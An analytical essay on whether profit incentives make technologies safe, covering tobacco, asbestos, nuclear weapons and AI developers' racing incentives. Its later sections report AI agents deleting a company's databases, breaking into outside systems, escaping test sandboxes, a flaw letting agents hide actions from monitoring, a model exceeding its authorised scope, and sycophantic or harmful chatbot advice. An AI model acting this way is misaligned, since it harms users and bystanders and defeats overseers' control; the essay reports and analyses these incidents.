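Tobacco is a hard case for the argument about users and bystanders because most of the people it kills are smokers. Most smokers started in their teens, nicotine is addictive, and a majority of American smokers say they want to stop, so many may keep smoking even when the danger outweighs the pleasure. If smokers did stop at that point, cigarettes could not have done great harm on balance. That conclusion is defensible, because the economist Kip Viscusi found in surveys that American smokers, if anything, overestimated their risk of lung cancer, which suggests that they had accepted it knowingly.

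Fear of cancer created a market for safer cigarettes. From the 1950s, manufacturers sold filter cigarettes, and later "light" ones, to worried smokers. Machines measured less tar in the smoke, but smokers compensated by inhaling more deeply or smoking more, and the new brands turned out to be about as deadly as the old ones. Customers could reward companies only for safety they could perceive, and nobody can perceive a change in their risk of getting cancer thirty years later.

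The companies also worked to keep customers uncertain. Le Menestrel and Rode's *Why did business not react with precaution to early warnings?* reports that internal documents from a Minnesota court case showed the companies knew about the effects of nicotine and deliberately obscured them. The industry later paid for new research institutes to prolong the debate over second-hand smoke.

About 42 per cent of American adults smoked in 1965, and about 12 per cent did in 2022. Part of this decline came from smokers who quit after learning of the danger, which is a market response, but they learned of it mostly from independent scientists and public health agencies. Taxes, advertising bans and smoke-free laws caused much of the remaining decline. Liability came late, with a 1998 settlement in which tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. They covered the cost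 largely by charging smokers higher prices.

Tobacco is one of four products in a widely quoted estimate of the deaths that commerce causes. In *Defining and conceptualising the commercial determinants of health*, Gilmore, Fabbri and colleagues (2023) use the Global Burden of Disease study for 2019 to attribute 19 million deaths a year, or 34 per cent of all deaths worldwide, to tobacco, alcohol, ultra-processed food and fossil fuels. They think this is probably too low because it leaves out other products, such as lead and prescription opioids. Using higher estimates for each product, they get 33 million deaths, or 58 per cent.

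The higher figure is much less reliable. It adds 11 million deaths from all unhealthy diets, including those with too little fruit or whole grain, where the harm comes from what people didn't eat rather than from a product they bought. Adding up deaths by cause can also count the same person more than once, such as a heavy smoker who lived in a polluted city. Neither total subtracts benefits, such as the heating and transport that fossil fuels provide, so neither can show that a product fails the net-harm standard.

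Of the 33 million deaths, about 23 million come from things that people smoke, drink or eat, and about 10 million from air pollution. Even allowing for people killed by second-hand smoke and drunk drivers, most of the victims were users. A product can therefore kill millions of its users if the harm comes slowly and the product is habit-forming or pleasant. Garfinkel's argument implies that such products did not make the world worse, but whether that is right depends on how far one trusts people's choices about them.

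### Why companies ignored early warnings

Le Menestrel and Rode looked for common patterns in the European Environment Agency's case studies, which include asbestos, leaded petrol, benzene and overfishing. In almost every case, the companies expected to make more money by carrying on. Because the agency mostly picked failures, their chapter can explain how incentives fail but not how often.

Reputation was usually a weak restraint on companies, because the public often hadn't heard the warnings about a product or didn't feel affected by them. A company that discovers a danger can keep quiet, and customers seldom reward one that speaks up. If the news gets out anyway, persuading people not to worry may cost less than changing the product. There were exceptions, such as European meat production, where public concern helped to end the use of growth hormones and some antibiotics. But such concern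 can be strong whether or not the evidence supports it.

Liability had gaps as well. British asbestos was cheap partly because families, the health service, insurers and building owners bore the cost of the damage. Laws on prevention and compensation existed from the 1930s, but the authorities did not apply them properly. A company also expects to pay less if each victim must prove that its product was a substantial cause of the illness. Compensation can take so long that it hardly affects the company's original decision. The European Environment Agency notes that victims of mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan waited from 1956 to 2004 for fair compensation and legal recognition of who was responsible.

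The American asbestos manufacturer Manville is a real example of the judgment-proof problem. It filed for bankruptcy in 1982 to deal with claims for asbestos disease, much of which precautions could have prevented decades earlier. Calculation only partly explains Manville's conduct. One of its presidents later blamed a culture of denial, in which managers at every level could not or would not believe in the long-term effects of a known hazard. Le Menestrel and Rode connect this with psychologists' findings that people interpret ambiguous evidence in their own favour. Higher damages may have little effect on managers who sincerely believe they will never have to pay them.

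The bankruptcy did change the company. In 1986 Manville learned of a possible link between its fibreglass and cancer, and labelled the product a possible carcinogen against its lawyers' wishes. The decision proved good for business. About five years later, the company realised that the excess of cancers among fibreglass workers was too small to justify the label.

The profit motive can also promote safety when one industry's product harms another industry. French oyster farmers at Arcachon supported limits on TBT, a paint additive that kept boat hulls clean but harmed oysters. Beekeepers campaigned against an insecticide they blamed for the loss of their bees. These businesses had the money and the motive to press for action, which scattered members of the public usually lack. But they were bystanders who needed the government to act, and such cases were a minority.

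### The conditions for a strong incentive

The theory and the cases point to five conditions under which profit gives a company a strong reason to make its product safe.

| Condition | Why it matters | Where it held | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harm is quick | Customers and courts can respond while the managers responsible are still there | Air crashes, boiler explosions | Smoking, asbestos |
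| The harm is visible | People cannot avoid or punish what they do not notice | Air crashes, boiler explosions | Leaded petrol |
| The harm is traceable | Victims have to show whose product hurt them | Air crashes | Air pollution from many sources |
| Buyers bear the harm | They can refuse to buy | Air crashes, smoking | Leaded petrol, factory boilers |
| The company can pay for the harm | Beyond its assets, further damage costs it nothing | Most product defects | Asbestos at Manville |

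Law can supply some of these conditions. A regulator can test for slow harms, accident investigators can trace a cause, and courts can make a company pay for harm to bystanders. Customers acting alone are likely to make a technology safe only where the first four conditions already hold. Even all five do not guarantee safety, since the 737 MAX met them reasonably well and still crashed twice.

The fifth condition is the hardest to create. A company with $2 billion can lose no more from a $10 trillion accident than from a $10 billion one, so it has no extra financial reason to prevent the larger one. Compulsory insurance can raise the limit, but only up to what insurers can pay, and no insurer could cover irreversible global damage.

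## Why weapons are left out of the comparison, and whether AI resembles them

Commercial incentives can make products safer because most customers want products that hurt nobody, but people who buy weapons want the power to hurt someone. Supporters of the argument from past technologies therefore leave weapons out of the comparison (premise 3). Whether AI still counts as an ordinary product then depends on how they distinguish ordinary products from weapons.

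### What sets weapons apart

Garfinkel argued that a product dangerous mainly to its own users can't make the world much worse, but treated weapons of mass destruction as a special case. Most of the danger from these weapons falls on other people. They are built to kill huge numbers of people at short notice, so there is always some risk that they will do so at the wrong moment. A government that relies on them to prevent an invasion will accept dangers that ordinary customers would not. The danger is also unusually hard to engineer away, because it often comes from someone's decision to use a weapon that works perfectly, for example after mistaking a false alarm for an attack. The more quickly a country can launch its weapons, the less time it has to discover such a mistake.

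The journalist Eric Schlosser describes this conflict between readiness and safety in *Command and Control* (2013), a history of accidents with American nuclear weapons. According to Newsday's *Eric Schlosser's Command and Control tracks nuclear mishaps*, a central theme of the book is the "always/never" dilemma, which is that a nuclear weapon should always explode when its owners intend it to and never at any other time. Wellerstein (2013) writes in *The final switch* that physicists at Los Alamos were already worrying about accidents in 1945, and that the two requirements can conflict. A lock that prevents an accidental explosion might also fail in a war and stop the weapon from exploding when it is meant to.

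American commanders feared that a surprise attack would destroy their bombers on the ground. For much of the Cold War, they kept some bombers armed and ready to take off within fifteen minutes, as The Nation's *Eric Schlosser and the Illusion of Nuclear Weapons Safety* recounts. During the 1960s they also kept bombers carrying hydrogen bombs in the air around the clock, and several crashed. One broke up over North Carolina in January 1961 and dropped two bombs. A government engineer later reviewed the accident and concluded that a single low-voltage switch had stopped one from exploding. In 1966 another bomber collided with a tanker aircraft over Spain. The conventional explosives in two of its four bombs went off and scattered plutonium over farmland. The flights ended only after a crash in Greenland in 1968, by which time missiles in silos and submarines could do the same job.

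Schlosser argues that secrecy made nuclear weapons more dangerous by shutting out people who might have spotted problems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Eric Schlosser's 'Command and Control' probes the safety of nukes* (2013). Airline crashes, by contrast, usually lead to published investigations that every manufacturer can read.

Secrecy also makes nuclear weapons accidents hard to count. The American military has long put the number of accidental launches, detonations, thefts and losses at no more than 32. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (2023), Schlosser says the official list contains errors and omits important events. The Guardian reported in 2013 that documents he had obtained recorded at least 700 significant accidents and incidents between 1950 and 1968, involving 1,250 weapons, though none caused a nuclear explosion.

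Supporters of leaving weapons out can reasonably say that this record is of little use for predicting the safety of products that sell only if they work safely. Keeping armed bombers in the air protected against a surprise attack, and air force commanders thought this worth a few crashes, but an airline gains nothing comparable by risking a crash.

In *When technology goes bad*, Clancy gives another reason to expect commercial technologies to be safer than weapons. Frontier research needs ever larger teams of specialists. People working on something beneficial can recruit them openly, while people who want to harm others have to work in secret. This is a fair point about criminals and terrorists, but it doesn't apply to governments. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, and most of them didn't know what they were making.

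### Four tests for drawing the line

Critics object that weapons include some of the most harmful technologies ever made, so leaving them out lowers the rate of harm by definition. The omission matters most when assessing the risk of extinction. *Extinction of the human species*, a research review, lists powerful weapons among the threats from technology, alongside accidental disasters and environmental damage.

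An exclusion is fair if people could have applied it before they knew the outcome. Researchers in a drug trial may turn away people with heart disease at the start, but they may not drop patients who have heart attacks after taking the drug. In the same way, someone who argues that technologies built for profit usually turn out safe may leave out technologies developed as weapons, but leaving out a commercial product because armies later found a use for it would hide a bad outcome.

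Excluding every technology with a military use would leave hardly anything in the comparison. Bhide (2024), in an essay for Project Syndicate, writes that military applications invariably develop alongside civilian ones, and mentions aircraft, motor vehicles and personal computers. He is fairly reassured, because advanced societies have developed laws and institutions to contain the resulting conflict and crime.

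Even mustard gas has a civilian counterpart. In the 1940s, doctors found that a close chemical relative of the gas could shrink tumours, and it became one of the first chemotherapy drugs. Changing Lanes' *Mustard Gas, Dynamite, Leaded Gasoline, and A.I* (2024), which compares AI with three products of industrial chemistry, nevertheless says that the gas never had any purpose other than destruction. Chemists made it several times in the nineteenth century without attracting much notice. In 1913 a flask of it broke in a Berlin laboratory and put an English chemist in hospital for two months. Four years later the German army was using it on the Western Front.

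A supporter could draw the line in at least four ways.

- The purpose test leaves out a technology if its inventors meant it to be a weapon.
- The payer test leaves it out if most of the money came from armed forces, or from governments seeking military power.
- The capability test leaves it out if someone could use it to kill or threaten people on a very large scale.
- The rivalry test leaves it out if buyers want it mainly to gain an advantage over rivals, who then have to keep up.

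The tests agree about hydrogen bombs and about refrigerators, but they disagree about many technologies in between.

| Technology | Purpose test | Payer test | Capability test | Rivalry test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamite | Stays in | Stays in | Borderline | Stays in |
| Nitrogen fixation | Stays in | Stays in, except in wartime | Borderline | Stays in, except in wartime |
| Nuclear fission | Stays in | Left out at first | Left out | Bombs left out, power stays in |
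| Rockets | Stays in | Left out until recently | Left out | Left out until recently |
| Synthetic biology | Stays in | Stays in | Left out | Stays in |

Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867 for tunnelling and demolition. Its explosive ingredient, nitroglycerine, was unstable and had killed his brother Emil three years earlier. Nobel made it safe to handle by mixing it with a fossil earth. This is the kind of improvement that premise 4 predicts, but it also made the explosive easier to carry into battle. Changing Lanes recounts that dynamite helped the Prussian army destroy French fortifications in 1870, while the French were still arranging the licences they needed to make it. Assassins soon used it too. Nobel had expected such destructive power to frighten governments into peace.

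Nitrogen fixation, which turns nitrogen from the air into ammonia, also began as a civilian project. The German company BASF started production in 1913, mainly for fertiliser. After the First World War cut Germany off from Chilean nitrate, the government paid for new factories to supply material for explosives. Fertiliser made this way now helps feed roughly half the world's people.

The purpose and payer tests give opposite results for rockets. Many of the early pioneers dreamed of space travel, but the German army paid for the first large rockets, and a modified Soviet missile launched the first satellite in 1957. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in 1938 through basic research, and governments paid for bombs years before anyone built a commercial power station. Synthetic biology, the redesign of living things, has mostly medical and industrial customers. Only the capability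 test clearly excludes it from the comparison, because the same knowledge might help someone make a disease more dangerous.

The rivalry test best fits the reason for leaving weapons out. Supporters think that commercial incentives produced the good record, and those incentives weaken when buyers will accept danger to get ahead of a rival. An inventor's purpose has little influence on later buyers, as Nobel's case shows. Capability affects how bad an accident or attack could be, but not how hard people will try to prevent one. The rivalry test has a drawback, though, because its answer can change quickly. French generals, for example, had no pressing need for dynamite until their opponents were using it.

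### How the borderline cases change the rate

Suppose a supporter has a list of 50 economic technologies, one of which did great harm. The table adds the five borderline technologies, then five weapons everyone agrees were harmful. The last column estimates the chance that the next technology causes human extinction, using Freitas-Groff's rule for events that have never happened, 0.5/(*n* + 1).

| Technologies counted | Number that did great harm | Rate of great harm | Estimated chance of extinction |
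|---|---|---|---|
| 50 economic technologies | 1 | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Those and 5 borderline ones, all harmless | 1 | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| Those and 5 borderline ones, 2 of them harmful | 3 | 5.5% | 0.9% |
| Those and 5 borderline ones, all harmful | 6 | 10.9% | 0.9% |
| Those, 5 harmful borderline ones and 5 weapons | 11 | 18.3% | 0.8% |

With undisputed weapons left out, the rate of great harm ranges from 1.8 to 10.9 per cent, depending largely on how people judge the borderline cases. Nitrogen fixation, for example, did great harm if one counts its use in explosive shells, but it is clearly not harmful by the net-harm standard because of the people it feeds.

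Garfinkel raised the possibility that even nuclear weapons have done more good than harm so far, if they have greatly reduced the risk of war between major powers and one gives little weight to the distant future. He added that this was perhaps not likely. A critic who adds weapons to the list as failures therefore needs to say which standard they fail.

The last column moves in the opposite direction. No technology has caused human extinction, so each one added to the comparison lowers the estimated risk. Leaving weapons out therefore makes AI look slightly more dangerous, but this is an artefact of giving every technology the same weight, whether it is a hydrogen bomb or a bicycle.

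Freitas-Groff partly avoids the problem by counting only inventions for which he could imagine a path to something like extinction. This is close to the capability test, since it ignores who made the invention and why. But his estimate depends far more on how he groups the inventions than on whether he includes a few weapons.

He also collected estimates for individual threats. One source put the chance that nuclear war ends humanity, or causes a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, at one in two million a year, and the chance for synthetic biology at one in a million. Such figures are very rough. The philosopher Toby Ord gave far higher ones in *The Precipice* (2020), putting the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in a thousand from nuclear war and one in thirty from engineered pandemics. The two sets of estimates differ enormously, but both put the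 risk from biology, a largely civilian field, above the risk from nuclear weapons. If they are right, a forecast of catastrophe depends more on whether the comparison includes borderline technologies than on whether it includes hydrogen bombs.

### AI under the four tests

The leading AI companies build general-purpose models to sell to consumers and businesses, so AI is an economic technology in its purpose. Its origins are more mixed, because the American military's research agency funded much of the academic work on AI from the 1960s onwards.

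Judged by who pays for it, AI also resembles civilian technology more than weapons for now. In mid-2025 the US Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, but the four companies earn far more from civilian customers. Military buyers could still affect safety out of proportion to what they spend. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that the evaluation of foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind chatbots) for national security is poised for a race to the bottom. It calls for military AI to meet established risk thresholds, as other defence and safety-critical systems must. The race to the bottom is a prediction, so it is weaker evidence than a record of accidents would be.

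Under the capability test, AI has become more like weapons. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyber capability. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework reserved that level for models that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI assigned the rating itself, and a company may gain some publicity by calling its product powerful. But the rating also had a commercial cost. Axios reported the same month, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities.

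Unlike a hydrogen bomb, these abilities have a large civilian use. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that defenders can use AI to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers find them. They think giving defenders powerful tools often shifts the balance in their favour, and that restricting AI could leave defenders worse off against attackers who build their own. Their argument is strongest where defenders get the tools early and can repair what they find, but a hospital or water company with old software and few engineers may learn of a flaw long before it can fix it.

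The rivalry test is the hardest to apply. *Winning the Race* (2025), the White House's plan for AI policy, describes the United States as competing for global dominance in AI. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such talk is common but think it mostly concerns developing models. When they wrote, they saw no similar rush to use AI carelessly. They also see no straightforward reason for countries to compete by lowering safety standards, because accidents mostly hurt people nearby. They note that nuclear power, unlike nuclear weapons, did not set off an arms race, and local fear of accidents held it back in many countries.

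Harm from nuclear accidents doesn't always stay local. Fallout from Chernobyl led to restrictions on some Welsh sheep farms that lasted until 2012. Harm from a cyber-capable model could spread further, because computer networks cross borders. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their essay and treat cyberattacks on other countries as misuse, separate from their argument about accidents. Their comparison with nuclear power therefore covers only part of what governments want AI for.

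A supporter might answer by splitting AI in two, as people do with fission, and keeping only the commercial half in the comparison. A physical difference helps to justify the split for fission, since most power stations run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while a bomb usually needs about 90 per cent. But India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

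A single AI model can help one customer repair software and another break into it. Separating commercial uses from weapon uses depends on controlling who gets access and training the model to refuse harmful requests. Narayanan and Kapoor call such training "extremely brittle" as a defence against misuse, because a model often can't determine a request's purpose. They conclude that the main defences should be elsewhere, such as in email filters and operating systems. If training can't reliably prevent a commercial model from being used as a weapon, it is hard to treat commercial AI as separate from weapons, with its own safety record.

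AI at the end of 2026 therefore resembles synthetic biology more than the hydrogen bomb. Its purpose and funding are civilian, but its capabilities are increasingly like a weapon's, and governments talk about it as a source of strategic advantage. Supporters can use the purpose or payer test to count AI as an economic technology, but they have to apply the same test to past technologies. The purpose test would add all five borderline technologies to the comparison, including fission and rockets. Under the rivalry test, the record of commercial products provides little evidence about AI wherever governments want it mainly to stay ahead of each other.

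### Accidents with weapon-like and commercial AI

Garfinkel found it easiest to imagine AI accidents making the world permanently worse if the systems resembled superweapons, which rivals might race to build. He thought the case for existential accidents was much harder to make if AI spreads gradually through many everyday uses. In ordinary commerce, an unsafe product tends to lose customers, and its makers have time to improve it.

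One answer is that gradual use of AI could do lasting harm without any accident. *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, describes a future in which people hand over more and more decisions to systems that pursue easily measured goals instead of what people want. Each system may still satisfy the customer who pays for it. Garfinkel's doubts about accidents therefore give little reassurance about this kind of harm.

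The best reply to the claim about accidents is that a commercial product can acquire weapon-like abilities without anyone meaning to build a weapon. A company can make money by improving a model's ability to write software, which will probably also make the model better at finding flaws in software. If such a model pursued a goal its makers had not intended, it could harm people who had never bought or used it. Garfinkel (2023), in *Catastrophic Risks from Unsafe AI*, likewise named dangerous capabilities and misalignment as the two key threats.

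This reply makes a serious accident with a commercial system easier to imagine, but it doesn't show that one is likely. The air force kept flying nuclear-armed bombers after repeated crashes because it thought the country's survival might depend on them. A company that discovers dangerous behaviour in a model usually has less at stake and can delay the sale. It would be in a position more like the air force's if it believed that a delay would give a competitor a decisive advantage, or if its government believed that a delay would give one to another country.

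## What incentives AI developers face

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, gave an early account of how the fear of falling behind rivals could make AI developers careless. They all worked at OpenAI at the time. They accepted that customers, liability and regulation push AI companies towards safety, as they do other companies. But they thought all three pressures were weaker in AI, and that competition could weaken them further.

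### Why the usual pressures may be weaker

Customers can only punish a company for dangers they know about. Askell and colleagues wrote that a buyer can't judge the safety of a neural network by inspecting it, any more than a passenger can judge aviation software. Waiting to see which systems fail is a poor plan if a failure might be irreversible. The developer may not know whether a system is safe either, because nobody can fully explain a network's decisions or test every possible input. An overconfident company could therefore release a dangerous system in good faith. Regulators have the same difficulty judging safety, and a company that dislikes one country's rules can move to another.

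The comparison with aviation is less gloomy than it sounds, because investigators and regulators judge aircraft software on passengers' behalf. How safe AI turns out to be may depend largely on whether anyone builds similar institutions for it.

Many of the harms also fall on people who never bought the product. If a court buys biased software to assess defendants, the defendants suffer. Some harms are too diffuse to blame on one company, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online. Others could fall on future generations, who can't sue the companies responsible.

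Competition adds to these problems because safety work takes time and money. If coming first is worth a lot, a company that cuts its safety work gains on its rivals and gives them a reason to cut theirs. Askell and colleagues argued that drug companies, which also want to be first, don't race to the bottom in this way because regulation, liability and customers already make them pay for their failures.

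They offered this as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios, not a forecast. The analysis assumes that coming first brings at least a moderate advantage, though they noted that later entrants to a market often do better because they can copy the leader. They also assumed, without believing it, that companies care only about profit. In 2019, hardly any laws were aimed at AI, which is no longer true.

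### Users, bystanders and everyone else

Developers have the strongest commercial incentive to prevent harm when the victim is a paying customer who notices at once. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) describes how an AI coding agent took nine seconds to delete the production databases and backups of a company called PocketOS, whose founder told the story publicly. Harm like this is quick, visible and easy to trace, and other customers can take their business elsewhere.

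Bad advice can harm a user gradually, and customers can't discipline a company over a danger that its product persuades them to discount. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* is about a 31-year-old woman with epilepsy who asked ChatGPT in January 2026 about reducing her medication. According to her parents' lawsuit, it gave her a schedule for stopping completely in about 25 days and at times encouraged her not to tell her doctors. She died in February. The New York Times found that she had expressed concern about the plan at least 158 times, but she kept using the product.

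Bystanders harmed by an AI product cannot respond by taking their business elsewhere, because they are not customers. The FBI recorded $893 million of reported losses from AI-enabled fraud in the United States in 2025, and someone cheated by a cloned voice will seldom learn whose model produced it. Break-ins by AI agents are easier to trace, but the victim may depend on the developer to tell them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, which it found by reviewing its models' behaviour.

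Some harms would be too large for any company to pay for. Thousands of businesses may rely on the same model, so one fault can hurt them all at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a single loss of $400 million, but not 10,000 claims arising from one AI provider's mistake. Other harms might appear too late. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* highlights a warning that models used to build their successors could pass on flaws that are hard to detect or repair.

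The filing is the prospectus that Anthropic published in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic also tells investors the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies preparing to sell shares usually list many risks, since investors may sue over one that was left out. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the document has little about the risks to everyone else. That focus is normal for a prospectus, but it also means that investors reading it are mainly asking what an accident would cost Anthropic.

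### Is racing a bad trade?

Unlike ordinary pollution, human extinction would also kill the people who caused it. Askell and colleagues noted that a company won't treat a harm as somebody else's problem if the company suffers from it too, though it may still give the harm too little weight.

Rohin Shah argued in his newsletter that a developer who races a little faster gains slightly more control over the future but makes extinction slightly more likely, which is a bad trade for that developer. The Nash equilibrium, the outcome that no developer can improve on by changing course alone, is therefore for every developer to be careful. He said he would worry more if people still disagreed about whether the risk was real by the time AI was powerful, or if racing a little more made a decisive advantage much more likely.

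An example with invented numbers shows why those two conditions matter. Two developers each choose whether to be careful or to race. If both are careful, each expects a future it values at 100 points. A developer that races against a careful rival takes 4 points from it, but if both race, neither gains on the other. Each developer that races adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that would leave both with nothing. Racing against a careful rival is then worth 104 × 0.95 = 98.8 points, less than the 100 points for being careful.

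The table shows one developer's expected points. In the middle column, the developer believes each racer adds only 1 percentage point of danger. In the last column, the danger is 5 percentage points again, but the winner takes 30 points from the loser instead of 4.

| What the two developers do | Sees the danger, small prize | Sees little danger, small prize | Sees the danger, large prize |
|---|---|---|---|
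| Both are careful | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| This one races, its rival is careful | 98.8 | 103.0 | 123.5 |
| This one is careful, its rival races | 91.2 | 95.0 | 66.5 |
| Both race | 90.0 | 98.0 | 90.0 |

In the first column, being careful is better whatever the rival does, as Shah argued. A developer that sees little danger expects to do better by racing, whatever its rival does. If its rival sees the real danger, the rival should still be careful, but everyone faces a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe because of one developer's mistake. With the large prize, both developers race even though they understand the danger perfectly, and each ends up with 90 points when they could have had 100.

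With a prize of *g* points and an added danger of *r* for each racer, racing benefits a developer whenever *g* is greater than 100*r*/(1 − *r*). If the prize is 4 points, a developer will race if it thinks the added danger is below about 3.8 per cent. Even with accurate beliefs, a selfish developer that counts its own loss but no one else's would therefore accept a chance of extinction of more than 3 per cent in return for a slightly larger share of the future.

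Disagreement also becomes more likely as more developers join. If each of five developers had an independent 20 per cent chance of badly underestimating the danger, the chance that at least one did would be 67 per cent. This weakens Shah's argument, in a reply to Bergal's readers, that groups are even more averse to risk than individuals and so are unlikely to try anything with a directly catastrophic effect. That may well be true of a group that decides together, but rival companies decide separately.

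Trust doesn't matter in the table, because each developer's best choice is the same whatever the other does. It would matter if one racer created the whole 5 per cent danger and a second added nothing. Both racing would then be worth 95 points to each, so the best reply to a racing rival would be to race. Askell and colleagues give a general condition for cooperating in such cases:

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*

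Here *p* is the chance that the rival is careful. The value to a developer is *a* if both are careful, *b* if it is careful while its rival races, *c* if it races while its rival is careful, and *d* if both race. If the prize is worth 4 points and a second racer adds no danger, these values are 100, 91.2, 98.8 and 95. A developer should then be careful only if it is more than 76 per cent confident that its rival will be too. Anything that lets companies check on each other raises *p*, and so does a long series of dealings in which each can retaliate if the other cheats. Very rapid progress would leave less time for such dealings.

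The danger therefore depends on what developers believe, and evidence can change their beliefs. Paul Christiano, whose views Shah summarised in the same newsletter, expected that clearer evidence of danger would make it easier to agree not to build unsafe systems, because nobody wants them. But Anthropic already describes the prize as large. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if this fails. A company selling shares has reasons to make its plan sound ambitious, but if Anthropic's managers believe this, they are closer to the last column than the first.

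### When companies slowed down

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice within three months in 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the first pause, which OpenAI announced in August. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, on the latest models it intended to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. The pause followed an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that the upcoming Astra model might reach OpenAI's Critical level for cyber capability. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI also shifted resources towards safety.

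These measures cost money. OpenAI said that higher security standards had caused significant costs and delays to its research, and it estimated that its new monitoring used 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. The headline of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* suggests that Meta did not slow down when OpenAI did.

The second pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* also links the pause to agents' unexpected activity on government websites. This time OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams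 of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped and reached the live internet. OpenAI then repaired the weaknesses.

The Straits Times reports that two outside AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also found an exploit in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. OpenAI's 11-day pause was short compared with the roughly 20 months that regulators kept the Boeing 737 MAX out of American service, but that grounding followed two fatal crashes, and OpenAI had no such accident.

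Customers can't have caused either pause directly, because the failures happened in research and testing, before any customer had the models. Legal risk is a likelier reason, since breaking into other people's computers is a crime and the victims can sue. Reputation is another, particularly for a company planning to sell shares to the public. The people in charge may also have been alarmed. OpenAI's explanation was that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. No public information shows how much each motive mattered.

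OpenAI went further and dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026). This is good evidence for premise 4, that commercial incentives make technologies safe, because OpenAI gave up a launch before the fault had hurt a customer. Expected complaints and lawsuits could have been reason enough, since a business that gives an agent access to its accounts and files wants one that keeps to its instructions.

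Anthropic similarly halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). The most likely causes are again legal risk, reputation and concern inside the company, since paying customers were not using those environments. Both companies strengthened their safeguards only after their agents had broken into outside organisations' systems.

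In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to pace the development of the most advanced AI. ANI (September 2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit outside evaluators. Admitting evaluators is a fairly small burden for a company and helps its rivals trust it. Slowing down is a much larger sacrifice, and Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as ruling out doing it alone. Anthropic would prefer everyone to be careful but won't be the only careful developer while its rivals race.

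### When they did not

In its earlier safety policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the new version dropped this promise, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Competition is the obvious cause of the change. Supporters can argue that if careful companies stop while careless ones continue, the world faces the same danger from worse developers. But if a second company in the race adds to the danger, as in the table, Anthropic makes the world riskier by continuing. If the danger comes entirely from the leader, stopping alone achieves little. Either way, a safety promise that lapses when competition is close offers no protection under the conditions in which Askell and colleagues expected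 companies to cut corners.

Customers helped both to cause and to correct a fault in GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. Users mocked it online, and the company began withdrawing it three days later, which is about as fast as market discipline gets. But according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and a trial group had seemed to like it. OpenAI released it even though some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

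The withdrawal restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, which many users loved. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained that the company brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI removed it from consumer ChatGPT in February 2026. As with tobacco, people's willingness to pay was a poor guide to safety, because customers were demanding a product that may have been dangerous to some of them. Several families now blame GPT-4o for deaths.

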